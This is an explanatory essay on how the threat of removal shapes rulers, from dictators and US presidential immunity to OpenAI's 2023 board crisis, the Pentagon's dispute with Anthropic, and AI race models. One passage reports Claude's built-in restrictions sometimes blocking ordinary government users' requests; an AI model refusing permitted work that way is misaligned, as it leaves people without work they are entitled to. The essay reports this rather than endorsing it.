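A governor who will not answer questions is hard to hold to account, and the public has a legitimate interest in whether a central banker committed fraud. But the president is making the accusation, choosing the panel and deciding what to do with its advice. Evidence from Brazil's audit courts suggests that appointees a politician has chosen freely tend to favour that politician's side, even when their jobs are safe. Cook's protection therefore depends less on the hearing than on the judges who may review it, whom the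 president cannot dismiss.

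## Rulers who fear what follows the loss of office

A ruler who loses office may go to prison or die. In *Which Way Out?*, Goemans (2008) compared what happened to national leaders after they lost power. About 8% of those who left in a regular way, such as after an election, suffered exile, jail or death, compared with 80% of those who left irregularly, such as through a coup. People who seize power have a reason to be harsh to the leader they depose, who may find new supporters and come back if left free.

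There are two ways to make such a ruler feel safer: make him harder to remove, or reduce the harm he faces after losing office. The second still leaves others free to remove him.

### Rulers who gather power into their own hands

A dictator usually tightens his hold by taking control of appointments, the security forces and the ruling party away from the colleagues who helped him rise. Political scientists call this personalization. *Personalization of power and repression in dictatorships* (Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and colleagues, 2020) used new data on how far each dictator has concentrated power, and concluded that personalization increases repression. If bad rulers acted mainly in self-defence, personalization should reduce repression, because a ruler who has concentrated power should have less to fear. Personalist regimes also became more common, rising from 23% of autocracies in 1988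 to 40% in 2010, according to CNAS (2021), an American think tank.

It is hard to tell whether concentrating power causes repression, because dictators often concentrate power after surviving a coup attempt, which also gives them a reason to arrest people. *Personalism and Purges*, which covers 109 autocracies from 1946 to 2008, found that more personalist regimes purged their elites less and relied more on winning over potential rivals with posts and favours. This finding and the evidence that personalist rulers are more repressive could both be right if these rulers win over the few people who could overthrow them and use force against everyone else.

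*The Personalist Penalty* (Blattman, Gehlbach and Yu, 2025) found that the slower growth of autocracies comes mainly from those where one person or a small elite holds power. Olson's theory suggests that a ruler firmly in power should at least look after the economy. But a personalist ruler may be hard to remove and still be frightened, because he has made losing office more dangerous for himself.

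### Why repression leads to bad advice

*Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?* (Egorov and Sonin, 2026) models this fear. Each time a ruler wins a struggle for power, she decides whether to execute the loser. An execution may give her a period without any challenger, but it also gives her a lasting reputation for repression, which makes losing power later more dangerous. A rival who overthrows her will not dare to let her live, because she would probably kill the rival if she ever returned to power.

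This changes whom she wants around her. The ruler in the model is sometimes vulnerable but does not know when. She can take a costly precaution that is certain to save her, or skip it and fall if she turns out to be vulnerable. An adviser sees signs of danger that she cannot see, and he can warn her or keep quiet. If he keeps quiet and she falls, the opposition rewards him. If he keeps quiet and she survives, she punishes him. He betrays her only when the reward is larger than

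$$R^* = w + \frac{(1-q)(1-\theta)}{q\theta}(w+\pi)$$

Here $q$ is the chance that the ruler is vulnerable, $w$ is the adviser's pay for loyalty, $\pi$ is the punishment for betrayal, and $\theta$ is how often the adviser reads the signs correctly. The threshold falls as $\theta$ rises. A very good adviser who sees danger can be almost certain that his silence will bring the ruler down, while a mediocre one has to worry that he has misread the signs and will be punished.

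Suppose that $q=0.2$, $w=1$ and $\pi=4$, and that the precaution costs the ruler 1. Suppose also that the opposition's offers follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 2, so very large offers are rare. The table compares two advisers the ruler could have when a challenge comes.

| | Adviser who is right 80% of the time | Adviser who is right 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Reward needed for betrayal | 6.0 | 2.1 |
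| Chance that he hides a danger he sees | 5% | 36% |
| Chance that the ruler falls | 4.8% | 7.8% |
| Chance that she pays for the precaution | 30% | 15% |
| Her expected loss if falling costs her 4 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Her expected loss if falling costs her 10 | 0.78 | 0.93 |

A ruler who expects to retire after losing office, and so would lose only 4, does better with the more competent adviser. One who expects to be executed prefers the adviser who makes more mistakes, because he seldom knows enough to gain by betraying her. But she also gets poor advice from him on matters where his loyalty was never in doubt. Egorov and Sonin think Vladimir Putin's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 was a mistake of this sort, because his inner circle had failed to warn him of the likely consequences.

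Expectations can keep the cycle going. The model always has an equilibrium in which every winner executes the loser, because a ruler who expects to be executed if she loses power gains nothing by sparing her rival. Under some conditions it also has an equilibrium in which no winner executes the loser, and losers survive to seek power again. Something like this happened in nineteenth-century Mexico, where 17 of 54 leaders held office more than once.

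The historical examples cannot test the model, because Egorov and Sonin chose rulers whose decisions had ended in disaster. They also mention an apparent exception, Francisco Franco, who brought capable economic reformers into Spain's government in the late 1950s, after about two decades in power. They reply that his regime had become much less repressive by then, and their model predicts better appointments when repression eases.

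China may offer a current example. In Kellogg Insight's *How Autocracies Unravel* (2023), Egorov argued that China had limited this cycle by replacing its presidents after about a decade, but he saw no reason to think it would avoid Russia's path in Xi Jinping's second decade. China's legislature abolished the two-term limit on the presidency on 11 March 2018, by 2,958 votes to two, and Xi began a third term in March 2023. In October 2025 the authorities announced the expulsion of nine senior officers from the Communist Party. One was He Weidong, a vice-chairman of the commission that runs the armed forces, who had risen under Xi. In January 2026 the defence ministry announced an investigation of Zhang Youxia, the most senior officer and supposedly a close ally of Xi.

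A ruler who had come to value loyalty above competence might well act like this. But Xi's anti-corruption campaign had brought down many generals before 2018, while the presidential term limit was still in force, and some of the officers may simply be guilty. The presidency is also the least powerful of his three main posts, and the other two, head of the party and head of the military commission, had no term limit. Above all, hardly anyone outside his circle knows how good the advice he gets is.

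### Supporters who can bring their leader down

In *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State* (2008), the economist Roger Myerson argued that a leader may be stronger if his own supporters can remove him. To win power, he needs people who will take risks for him in return for a share of what he wins. Once he has won, he is tempted to keep their share for himself. If nobody could punish him for that, his supporters would expect it and refuse to take the risks.

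In Myerson's model, a ruler collects a steady income and pays "captains" to help him fight off challengers. Suppose he takes in 100 a year, a challenger with ten captains arrives about every five years, and the ruler also has ten captains. Fighting costs a captain 5.5, and everyone discounts the future at 10% a year. The captains will fight only if each gets at least 3.3 a year while the ruler survives. (The side with more captains is more likely to win, and the example sets Myerson's measure of returns to scale at 1.5.)

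| What the ruler does after winning | Value to the ruler |
|---|---|
| Pays all ten captains | 335 |
| Secretly stops paying three of them | 340 |
| Pays nobody and has no support against the next challenger | 333 |

If the captains never talk to each other, the ruler gains by cheating three of them, because the other seven will keep fighting, unaware that their side is weaker. Everyone can foresee this, so he could not have recruited ten captains at that wage. Suppose instead that the captains meet regularly at a court and all desert him if he cheats one. He then has to choose between the first and last rows, so he pays everybody. Giving up the ability to cheat in secret therefore gets him a larger army.

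The threat must also be believable. After the ruler cheats one captain, the other nine might prefer to make a new deal with him. Myerson concluded that if leaders and captains can always renegotiate this way, a leader cannot recruit anyone unless his supporters have a court that can cause his downfall.

This seems to contradict Egorov and Sonin, whose ruler is in danger because a subordinate can bring her down, but the subordinates act for different reasons. Egorov and Sonin's adviser betrays the ruler when the opposition offers him enough, however well she has governed, so to her the risk is largely arbitrary. Myerson's captains desert a leader because he broke a promise, so his removal depends on his conduct. A dictator who gets rid of every subordinate capable of betraying him will also lose the ones who made his promises credible.

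But Myerson's court does little for anyone outside it. The leader's contract is with the people who fight for him, and they have no reason to object if he keeps his promises to them by overtaxing everyone else. The court also makes his army better at defeating challengers who would have governed more fairly.

### Wars that frightened rulers start or prolong

Fear of a violent end can also affect how rulers handle foreign conflicts. Goemans found that such conflicts barely change a leader's chance of losing office in a regular way but significantly affect the chance of irregular removal. A ruler who starts a war can send potential plotters to the front. In 1978 Idi Amin, Uganda's dictator, purged his inner circle, and part of his army revolted. When survivors fled to Tanzania, he sent soldiers over the border after them. Tanzanian troops later found the bodies of 120 Ugandan soldiers in an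 area where the Tanzanians had not been fighting. Their commanders concluded that the dead were executed mutineers whom Amin's side had tried to pass off as battle casualties.

Goemans had earlier used leaders' fear of punishment to explain why the German and Russian governments kept fighting the First World War after they realized they were losing. In 2010 he and Alexandre Debs developed the idea into a formal model, in which leaders are more willing to make concessions for peace when the outcome has less effect on their hold on office and when losing office would harm them less. Suppose a concession is 10 percentage points more likely than fighting to bring a ruler down, and war does him 5 units of personal harm. If losing office would do him 20 units of harm, the extra risk from conceding amounts to 2 units, so he concedes. If losing office would do him 200 units of harm, the extra risk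 amounts to 20, so he fights. Debs and Goemans suggested that this helps explain why democracies seldom fight each other, because their leaders usually do fairly well after leaving office.

### Exile before and after 1998

Amin himself lived comfortably after losing power. About 300,000 people had died under his rule, but when Tanzanian troops and Ugandan rebels closed in on the capital in 1979, he fled by plane and eventually settled in a villa in Saudi Arabia. This was hardly just, but his departure spared Kampala a last stand.

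Rulers who preside over mass atrocities can no longer rely on exile, according to Krcmaric's *Leaders, Exile, and the Dilemmas of International Justice* (2018). In 1998 governments agreed to create the International Criminal Court, and British police arrested Chile's former dictator Augusto Pinochet in London, the first time a foreign state had arrested a former leader for international human rights crimes. Before then, leaders who had presided over mass atrocities went into exile about as often as other leaders. Since then they have been about six times less likely to do so.

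In his later book, *The Justice Dilemma*, Krcmaric found that a civil war is now half as likely to end while such a leader is in power, and that today's leaders are over six times less likely to start mass killings than those before 1998. He attributes both to exile now being safe only for leaders who have not committed atrocities.

For example, suppose a ruler has a 50% chance of surviving a revolt, or 60% if his army massacres civilians. Staying in power is worth 10 to him, safe exile 0, and prison or death −10. If he starts to lose, he can flee or make a last stand. A last stand succeeds one time in five, so it is worth −6 on average.

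| Who can go safely into exile | Value of holding back | Value of a massacre | What the ruler chooses | What he does if he has already ordered a massacre and is losing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every ruler | 5 | 6 | Massacre | Goes into exile |
| Only rulers who held back (others face a 90% chance of arrest) | 5 | 3.6 | Holds back | Makes a last stand |

Limiting exile in this way is better for people whose ruler has not yet decided whether to order a massacre, but it hurts those whose ruler has already killed. The rule is also hard to keep, because once a war is under way, mediators will want to end it by offering him exile. With these numbers, he will order the massacre if he thinks the chance of such an offer is more than about 58%. The Congolese government had a similar problem at Sun City, where rewarding rebels for ending their fight seems to have encouraged others to take up arms.

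Krcmaric's evidence is stronger on exile than on deterrence. Most other changes around the end of the century should have affected all leaders, so they do not easily explain why a gap in exile opened between leaders who had committed atrocities and those who had not. The figure on mass killings compares one period with another, so anything else that reduced such killings after 1998 could have contributed to the difference.

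Such leaders have more to fear than international courts. A doctoral dissertation by Prorok studied civil wars between 1980 and 2010, a period that began long before Pinochet's arrest. Wars under leaders culpable for them were less likely to end or bring concessions, and these leaders were more likely to be punished if the war went badly. Fear of enemies at home may therefore explain some of their reluctance to stop fighting.

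Recent cases suggest that exile now depends on finding a protector who can defy the courts. Krcmaric cited Syria's Bashar al-Assad as a ruler who preferred to fight on. Assad did so for years, but he fled to Moscow when rebels reached Damascus in December 2024. Sheikh Hasina, the prime minister of Bangladesh, had fled to India four months earlier after a deadly crackdown on protesters, and a Bangladeshi tribunal sentenced her to death in her absence in November 2025. Rodrigo Duterte, a former president of the Philippines, stayed in his country, where police arrested him in March 2025 and sent him to the International Criminal Court. Even staying in office may not keep a ruler safe. In January 2026, as CNAS notes, the United States seized Venezuela's sitting president, Nicolás Maduro, and took him to face trial for drug trafficking. These cases might lead other rulers to care more about finding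 a powerful ally than about avoiding crimes.

A review in The Foreign Service Journal (2021) accepts that prosecutions may prolong wars but argues against giving up accountability for that reason. Justice in Conflict's *Before you go Supporting Exile for Gaddafi, Beware of What You Assume* (2011) questions the assumption that Libya's Muammar Gaddafi should go, which was shared by those who wanted him in exile and those who wanted him in court. Neither side could guarantee that the rebels would not commit atrocities of their own.

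### Pinochet's senate seat and Saleh's immunity

Some rulers have arranged to be protected at home after they leave office. The constitution that Pinochet's regime introduced in 1980 gave former presidents who had served at least six years a seat in the Senate for life, with immunity from prosecution. After losing a referendum on his rule, Pinochet gave up the presidency in 1990 but remained head of the army. Troops staged shows of force in 1990 and 1993, when investigators were looking into army payments to his son. He took his Senate seat in March 1998 and was arrested in London seven months later.

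Britain released Pinochet on health grounds in 2000, and Chile's Supreme Court stripped him of his immunity that August. He died in 2006 without a conviction. His protection lasted long enough for elected governments to establish themselves, and then failed. That was a good outcome for Chile, but other rulers could see from it that a promise of safety may not last, especially if foreign courts had no part in making it.

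Ali Abdullah Saleh, who had ruled in Yemen for more than three decades, agreed to step down in 2011 after mass protests. Yemen's parliament gave him immunity in January 2012. He stayed in the country as head of his party, and at first his relatives kept important military commands. He then allied himself with the Houthis, a rebel movement he had fought as president, and forces loyal to him helped them capture the capital in 2014. The Houthis killed him in December 2017, after he turned against them.

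Saleh's immunity achieved its supporters' short-term aim of getting him out of office, but it left him the means to take power back. Pinochet also kept soldiers who would act for him, but he mostly used them to protect himself, and Chile had a much stronger state than Yemen. Two cases are too few to show how much the outcomes depended on the terms of the deal and how much on the country.

One remedy is to withdraw a former ruler's immunity if he returns to armed politics. The Democratic Republic of the Congo has tried this with Joseph Kabila, who became a senator for life after leaving the presidency in 2019. In May 2025 the Senate lifted his immunity over allegations, which he denied, that he was supporting the M23 rebels. Days later he appeared in Goma, a city they controlled, and that September a military court sentenced him to death in his absence. The threat of losing immunity does little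 to deter a former ruler who can live beyond the government's reach.

Guaranteeing a ruler's safety but not his office therefore makes departure easier only if others can still stop him from returning to power. The guarantee also affects how he rules before he leaves. In Egorov and Sonin's model, a milder fate for fallen rulers should improve the advice they get, because they have less to fear from competent subordinates. But a milder fate also makes a reputation for repression less dangerous, so rulers have less reason to spare their opponents.

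### Immunity for American presidents

The US Supreme Court considered a similar trade-off in *Trump v. United States* (2024). Prosecutors had charged Donald Trump with conspiring to overturn the result of the 2020 election, and he argued that a former president was immune from prosecution for official acts. The court largely agreed, by six votes to three. Presidents have absolute immunity when they use powers the Constitution gives them alone, such as granting pardons. For other official acts they have at least presumptive immunity, which prosecutors can overcome only by showing that the charge would not endanger the authority and functions of the executive branch. They have no immunity for private acts.

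Writing for the majority, Chief Justice Roberts gave two main reasons. The first was that presidents who feared prison might hesitate to make bold decisions, much as Hamilton had feared that officials without secure tenure would give way to public anger. The second was that if each president could prosecute the last, the result might be an executive branch that "cannibalizes itself". This resembles the cycle in Egorov and Sonin's model, in which every winner punishes the loser for fear of what the loser would do on returning to power.

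Justice Sotomayor, writing for the three dissenters, replied that the Constitution contains no such immunity. It allows criminal charges against an official whom Congress has already impeached and convicted, and Hamilton had written that a former president would be liable to prosecution. She warned that a president who ordered the military to assassinate a rival, or organized a coup to stay in power, would now be immune. The majority dismissed such warnings as fear-mongering about extreme hypotheticals. The dissenters also thought that a president should hesitate before committing a crime, and that grand juries, judges and the burden of proof already protected former presidents from baseless charges.

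The majority had some reason to worry about retaliation. No former president had faced criminal charges before 2023, when Trump was charged in four cases, and in 2024 he was campaigning partly to stay out of prison. After he won, prosecutors dropped the election case because the Justice Department does not prosecute sitting presidents. But the ruling protects presidents from justified charges as well as vindictive ones. It also differs from Saleh's immunity, which covered what he had already done and was given in exchange for his resignation. An American president gets immunity in advance, for acts that nobody can foresee, without giving up anything in return.

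Deterrence matters most in a president's second term, when voters can no longer punish him. Voters could not punish Brazil's mayors in their final terms either, but prosecutors still seemed able to deter them. Congress can still remove a president for misconduct, but only with two thirds of the Senate, and it has never done so. Courts could instead screen out vindictive charges case by case, as they are doing with the accusations against Lisa Cook, and let the others go to trial.

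## Attempts to constrain AI companies: OpenAI's board and the Pentagon's action against Anthropic

OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, but he was back within days. This happened even though the heads of AI companies should be much easier to remove than dictators, since they can usually expect wealth and another job after losing power, rather than prison or exile.

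### OpenAI's board and the staff letter

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit that promised to develop AI for everyone's benefit. In 2019 it set up a company that could take investors' money but capped their returns, and the nonprofit's board kept control. The directors owed their duty to the mission, not to investors, and Microsoft, the largest investor, had no seat on the board. A majority of the directors could dismiss the chief executive without proving misconduct.

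Four of OpenAI's six directors removed Sam Altman as chief executive on 17 November 2023. They were Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and three people from outside the company, Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley. The other two directors were Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who lost the chairmanship and resigned. The board publicly said Altman had been "not consistently candid in his communications with the board" but gave no examples.

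Toner later said the directors had kept their plan secret because they expected Altman to do everything he could to stop it. Secrecy let them carry it out, but it also left the staff and Microsoft unprepared. Microsoft soon offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and anyone who followed them. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft unless the directors reinstated Altman and resigned.

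Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, had complained to the board about Altman's management but was the first to sign, according to 中国企业家杂志's *因“缺乏信任”被罢免的CEO，如何重返董事会？* (2026), a Chinese magazine article based on Karen Hao's book about OpenAI. Sutskever signed too. Four days after the dismissal, the board agreed to take Altman back. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left the board, D'Angelo stayed, and Bret Taylor and Larry Summers joined as new directors.

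The letter doesn't show how much loyalty motivated the employees, who were about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at around $86 billion. Altman's departure put that deal at risk. The employees had leverage because they were hard to replace, which may not last if AI can do their work. In Myerson's model, supporters keep a leader honest by threatening to desert him. At OpenAI, employees threatened to desert the board that was trying to hold Altman to account. The public, whom the board was supposed to serve, could make no similar threat.

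OpenAI's unusual structure may not have mattered much. Nvidia, an ordinary listed company, announced on 12 November 2026 the resignation of its co-founder Jensen Huang as chief executive. It had reinstated him by 23 November, when KGTV published *Jensen Huang was reinstated at Nvidia. What happened to other ousted CEOs?* (2026).

### What remains disputed about Altman's dismissal

In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of an inquiry that its new directors had commissioned from the law firm WilmerHale. The firm found that the old board had lost trust in Altman and had acted within its powers, but that his conduct did not require his removal. It also found that concerns about product safety had not prompted the board's decision. OpenAI did not publish the full report.

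Toner gave a less favourable account two months later. She said the board had learned about ChatGPT's release from Twitter, and that Altman had given it inaccurate information about safety procedures. In October 2025 Sutskever testified that he had sent the outside directors a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a consistent pattern of lying. He had relied heavily on Murati for the evidence.

These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because a board can lose trust in someone who misinforms it about safety without believing that any product is dangerous. The main dispute is whether Altman misled the directors, and how seriously. No independent body has published findings on that.

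### Who can remove OpenAI's chief executive now

Sutskever was testifying in a lawsuit by Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, who accused it of betraying its charitable purpose. A jury heard the case in 2026, but Altman was still chief executive that August, according to *AI* (Parekh, 2026), a newsletter post that described Brockman as running daily operations.

OpenAI had also planned to end the nonprofit's control of the company. It gave up that plan in May 2025 after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee charities in their states. In the restructuring it completed that October, the nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, with about 26% of the company. Microsoft held about 27%, but the Foundation appoints and can remove the company's directors.

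The company's board can dismiss the chief executive with or without cause, as is usual for officers of Delaware corporations. If the board refuses to act, the Foundation can replace its directors. But when the restructuring took effect, nearly the same people sat on both boards, including Altman, so the Foundation is a weaker second check in practice than it is formally. The attorneys general are more independent, and although they cannot dismiss Altman, they can enforce the commitments OpenAI made to them, including one to put the mission ahead of profit in decisions about safety.

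The failed removal probably made Altman more secure, at least for a while. Three of the four directors who voted against him lost their seats, and he was back on the board within four months. Any later board also knew that most of the staff might leave if it dismissed him. But the employees whose support matters may have changed since 2023. More than a dozen executives had recently left by August 2026, according to the Ukrainian news report *Керівники OpenAI звільняються з компанії* (Сизов, 2026). Nobody can tell how secure Altman is now without another attempt to remove him.

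It is even harder to say whether this security changed his conduct. Complaints about his candour go back well before the crisis. 中国企业家杂志, citing Hao's account, reports that some researchers on Dario Amodei's team thought the 2019 deal gave Microsoft more access to OpenAI's technology than Altman had told them. In May 2024 Jan Leike, who had led a safety team, resigned and said that safety had taken second place to products. That month it also emerged that OpenAI had threatened to take away departing employees' shares unless they promised never to criticize it. Altman said he had not known about this, and OpenAI dropped the practice. But the practice was older than the crisis, and OpenAI was also growing quickly and facing stronger rivals, so none of this shows that he behaved better or worse because the board had failed to remove him.

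### The Pentagon's demand

Amodei left OpenAI and helped found Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. American intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Anthropic's terms prohibited them from using it for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system could choose and attack a target by itself.

In autumn 2025 the Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, asked Anthropic to allow all lawful uses of Claude. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two. On 24 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, said he would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk if it did not accept within three days. He also said he might use another law to force Anthropic to supply Claude without restrictions.

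Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. On 3 March Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two different laws. In court the Justice Department described the measures more narrowly, conceding that defence contractors could still use Claude for other work, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* (2026).

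The government's main argument, made on democratic grounds, was that a supplier should not be able to veto a military operation the law permits. Voters choose the president, who appoints the people who run the armed forces, and nobody elected Anthropic. The Supreme Court used similar reasoning in *Slaughter* when it objected to officials whom the president could not dismiss.

The Pentagon also argued that it could not rely on Claude in a war. A defence official, Emil Michael, wrote that Anthropic could change the model's safeguards and might disable the model if it thought the military had crossed the company's limits. He cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in an operation abroad. Press reports that Anthropic gave the court identified this as the operation that captured Nicolás Maduro. Michael also said that Anthropic had suggested the department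 call the company in real time to ask for exceptions. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argued that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but that a vendor that reserves control over lawful uses creates uncertainty in military operations.

Anthropic replied that Claude was not reliable enough to make lethal decisions alone, and that existing law did not account for what AI could do with data about Americans. It said it had never objected to particular military operations and had no way to alter or switch off a model after delivering it. It had also offered to help the department move to another supplier. The restrictions had been in place for about two years, during which the department gave Anthropic a top-secret security clearance and an agreement worth up to $200 million.

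### Two courts and two laws

On 27 August 2026, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled mostly for Anthropic in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The law at issue lets the defence secretary exclude a supplier to prevent an "adversary" from sabotaging or subverting military systems. Lin found that Anthropic did not fit this description, and that officials had punished it for publicly criticizing the government. She pointed out that the day after Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a national security risk, Michael told the company a deal was "very close". Her ruling left the department free to choose another supplier.

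The other law is broader, and only the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, can review designations under it. The court ruled for the government by two votes to one on 25 September in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). This law covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product to disrupt its use, and the majority held that no bad motive was necessary. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Anthropic might be unable to change a delivered model, but it would train every replacement, and the military could not keep using old versions forever.

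The majority also noted that Claude's built-in restrictions had sometimes blocked requests from government users. In the example Lin examined, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. She also found that the department tests each new model before using it.

The rulings on the designations are compatible because the two laws define the risk differently, but they conflict more directly on motive. The appeals court found that the department excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its opinions. Lin thought the refusal alone would not have led to these measures. She cited the government's statement in a filing that Anthropic might secretly alter its model regardless of what the contract allowed, and took this as a concession that accepting the terms would not have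 prevented the measures.

In her dissent, Judge Karen Henderson argued that the broader law also requires deliberate subversion, and that a company openly enforcing its terms does not meet that requirement. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would also have to agree to the secretary's demands or risk the same label. A supplier that depends on military contracts would have good reason to accept whatever officials ask, particularly if its rivals already have.

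On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the secretary almost unchecked power over contractors and that the department had skipped the notice the law requires, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the court would probably grant it, because it had reversed three major rulings that had favoured the executive since 2018. The designation under the broader law remains in force.

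### Comparing the two attempts

| | OpenAI's board and Altman | The Pentagon and Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who imposed the sanction | Four of six directors | The president and the defence secretary |
| What the target stood to lose | His post | Federal business and some private customers |
| Reason for it | Alleged lack of candour, still disputed | Refusing a contract term (appeals court) or public criticism (California court) |
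| Chance to answer the charges first | None | None, although the two sides had negotiated for months |
| Independent review | A law firm that the new directors chose, after his return | Federal courts |
| Result | Staff and Microsoft forced a reversal within days | One designation struck down, the other in force |

Altman's dismissal was closer to conduct-linked removal, because the directors, who were supposed to supervise him, accused him of misleading them. The Pentagon's sanction against Anthropic depended on the company's conduct only if the appeals court is right about the motive. Even then, Anthropic had openly refused a customer's terms, which is not an abuse of power. If Lin is right that accepting the terms would not have helped, Anthropic faced something closer to arbitrary removal risk.

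Two incidents cannot show how the threat of removal generally affects people who control AI. One involved an individual's job and the other a company's access to customers, and it is not known what would have happened in either case without the sanction.

Both cases show a practical drawback of acting before the accused can answer, as Trump did with Lisa Cook. OpenAI's directors had a better excuse than Trump, since Altman might have stopped the vote, but they lost the chance to test their evidence and explain it to the staff. The Pentagon claimed urgency, and the appeals court accepted that the department could hear Anthropic afterwards. But Lin found that the Pentagon's risk assessment rested on a misunderstanding of how Claude works, which Anthropic could easily have corrected if asked.

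## Proposals to give one AI project a secure lead

An AI developer can also lose its position to a faster rival, even if nobody dismisses its leaders or cuts off its customers. Caution can make this more likely, because a company that spends six months testing a model gives its competitors six months to catch up.

A long lead would remove much of that punishment. A developer two years ahead can spend a year on tests and still finish first, while one two months ahead cannot. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has applied this reasoning to countries. He thinks the United States is far enough ahead of China to take reasonable precautions, according to *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Others propose creating such a lead by merging rival projects into one.

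### A race in which caution costs speed

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models the argument mathematically. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability $c$, equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and $\mu$, and chooses a safety level $s$ between 0 and 1. The team with the highest $c-s$ finishes first. Its AI works as intended with probability $s$ and otherwise causes a disaster.

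Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at $1-e$, where $e$ is the enmity between teams. When $e$ is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and when $e$ is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

If the teams know each other's capabilities, what matters is the leader's advantage over the second team, $\Delta$. To overtake a leader with safety level $s$, the second team must go just below $s-\Delta$, which is then its own chance of success. If it stays behind, the leader's likely success is worth $s(1-e)$ to it. Overtaking therefore doesn't pay as long as $s-\Delta \le s(1-e)$, or $s \le \Delta/e$. The leader wants to be as safe as it can without losing, so it chooses

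$$s = \min\left(1, \frac{\Delta}{e}\right)$$

The table applies this to two teams.

| Leader's advantage $\Delta$ | Enmity $e$ | Leader's safety level $s$ | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (narrow) | 0.8 | 0.125 | 87.5% |
| 0.6 (wide) | 0.8 | 0.75 | 25% |
| 0.1 (narrow) | 0.2 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 0.6 (wide) | 0.2 | 1 | 0% |

A wide lead makes the leader much safer, but so does lower enmity between teams. Halving the enmity has the same effect as doubling the lead. Armstrong and colleagues suggested that teams could reduce enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries or agreeing on common aims.

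More teams usually make the race more dangerous, because the second team is likely to be closer to the first. With $n$ teams, the leader's average advantage is $\mu/(n+1)$, so it halves when the number of teams rises from two to five. More information can also increase the danger. With $\mu$ and $e$ both at 0.8, the chances of disaster are as follows.

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
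|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 50% | 80% |
| Only its own capability | 70% | 84% |
| Everyone's capability | 67% | 83% |

A leader that knows it is far ahead can keep its precautions, but one that knows a rival is close will cut them. The second effect is larger in this model, so the danger rises overall when teams know each other's capability. Extra teams also increase the danger, with one exception. If teams know only their own capability, and capability affects who wins much more than cutting corners does, extra teams reduce the danger. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team seldom beats a large field.

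The model is simplified in two ways that matter for the proposal to create a secure leader. Teams choose their safety level once and can't respond to each other afterwards. The model also leaves out what the winner does with its AI, so a team that finishes safely and then rules everyone else counts as a complete success.

### Rivals who can see each other pause

More recent models let rivals respond to each other. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two firms that keep advancing a dangerous technology until each decides to stop for good. In the model, the firms always take the technology at least as far as a monopolist would, which supports the case for a single leader.

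But rivals can also keep each other from going much further. If each firm knows that the other is rational and sees immediately when the other stops, both stop by the point where the risk outweighs the profit from pulling ahead, because each knows that its rival will notice and stop too. If they find out slowly, or if each suspects that the other will never stop, they may race until disaster strikes. At moderate levels of trust, finding out faster can also backfire by tempting each firm to wait for the other to stop first.

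Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, then allowed firms to pause and resume. In this model, AI is dangerous only when its capabilities are ahead of safety research, which advances at a steady speed. Suppose both firms' profits grow by 10% a year if they race and by 5% if they keep pace with safety research. Both firms do better by keeping pace if racing brings a constant risk of disaster above 5% a year.

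A secure lead doesn't guarantee restraint. At intermediate levels of risk, firms can settle into either racing or pacing, where they hold back for safety. Racing stops being an equilibrium only when the risk is high. Firms that care more about future profits are more likely to hold back, much as Olson's bandit spares villages that he expects to keep taxing. When firms are pacing, the leader does pause, but it may first use its lead to go somewhat beyond what is safe.

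Information has a better effect here than in the 2013 model because firms can respond to it by pausing as well as by cutting corners. Pacing is harder when firms can hide their most capable systems, because a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival reacts.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches the bleaker result that, when the winner gains a large enough advantage, rivals in its model race no matter how terrible the shared catastrophe would be. If real developers believe winning would bring that large an advantage, letting them watch each other may not be enough to prevent a race, and the case for having only one developer is stronger.

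### Merging the Western projects

Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson examined that option in Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can match people at nearly all intellectual work. Hadshar and Davidson tentatively judged that a merger would do more harm than good, mainly by concentrating power, but were very unsure.

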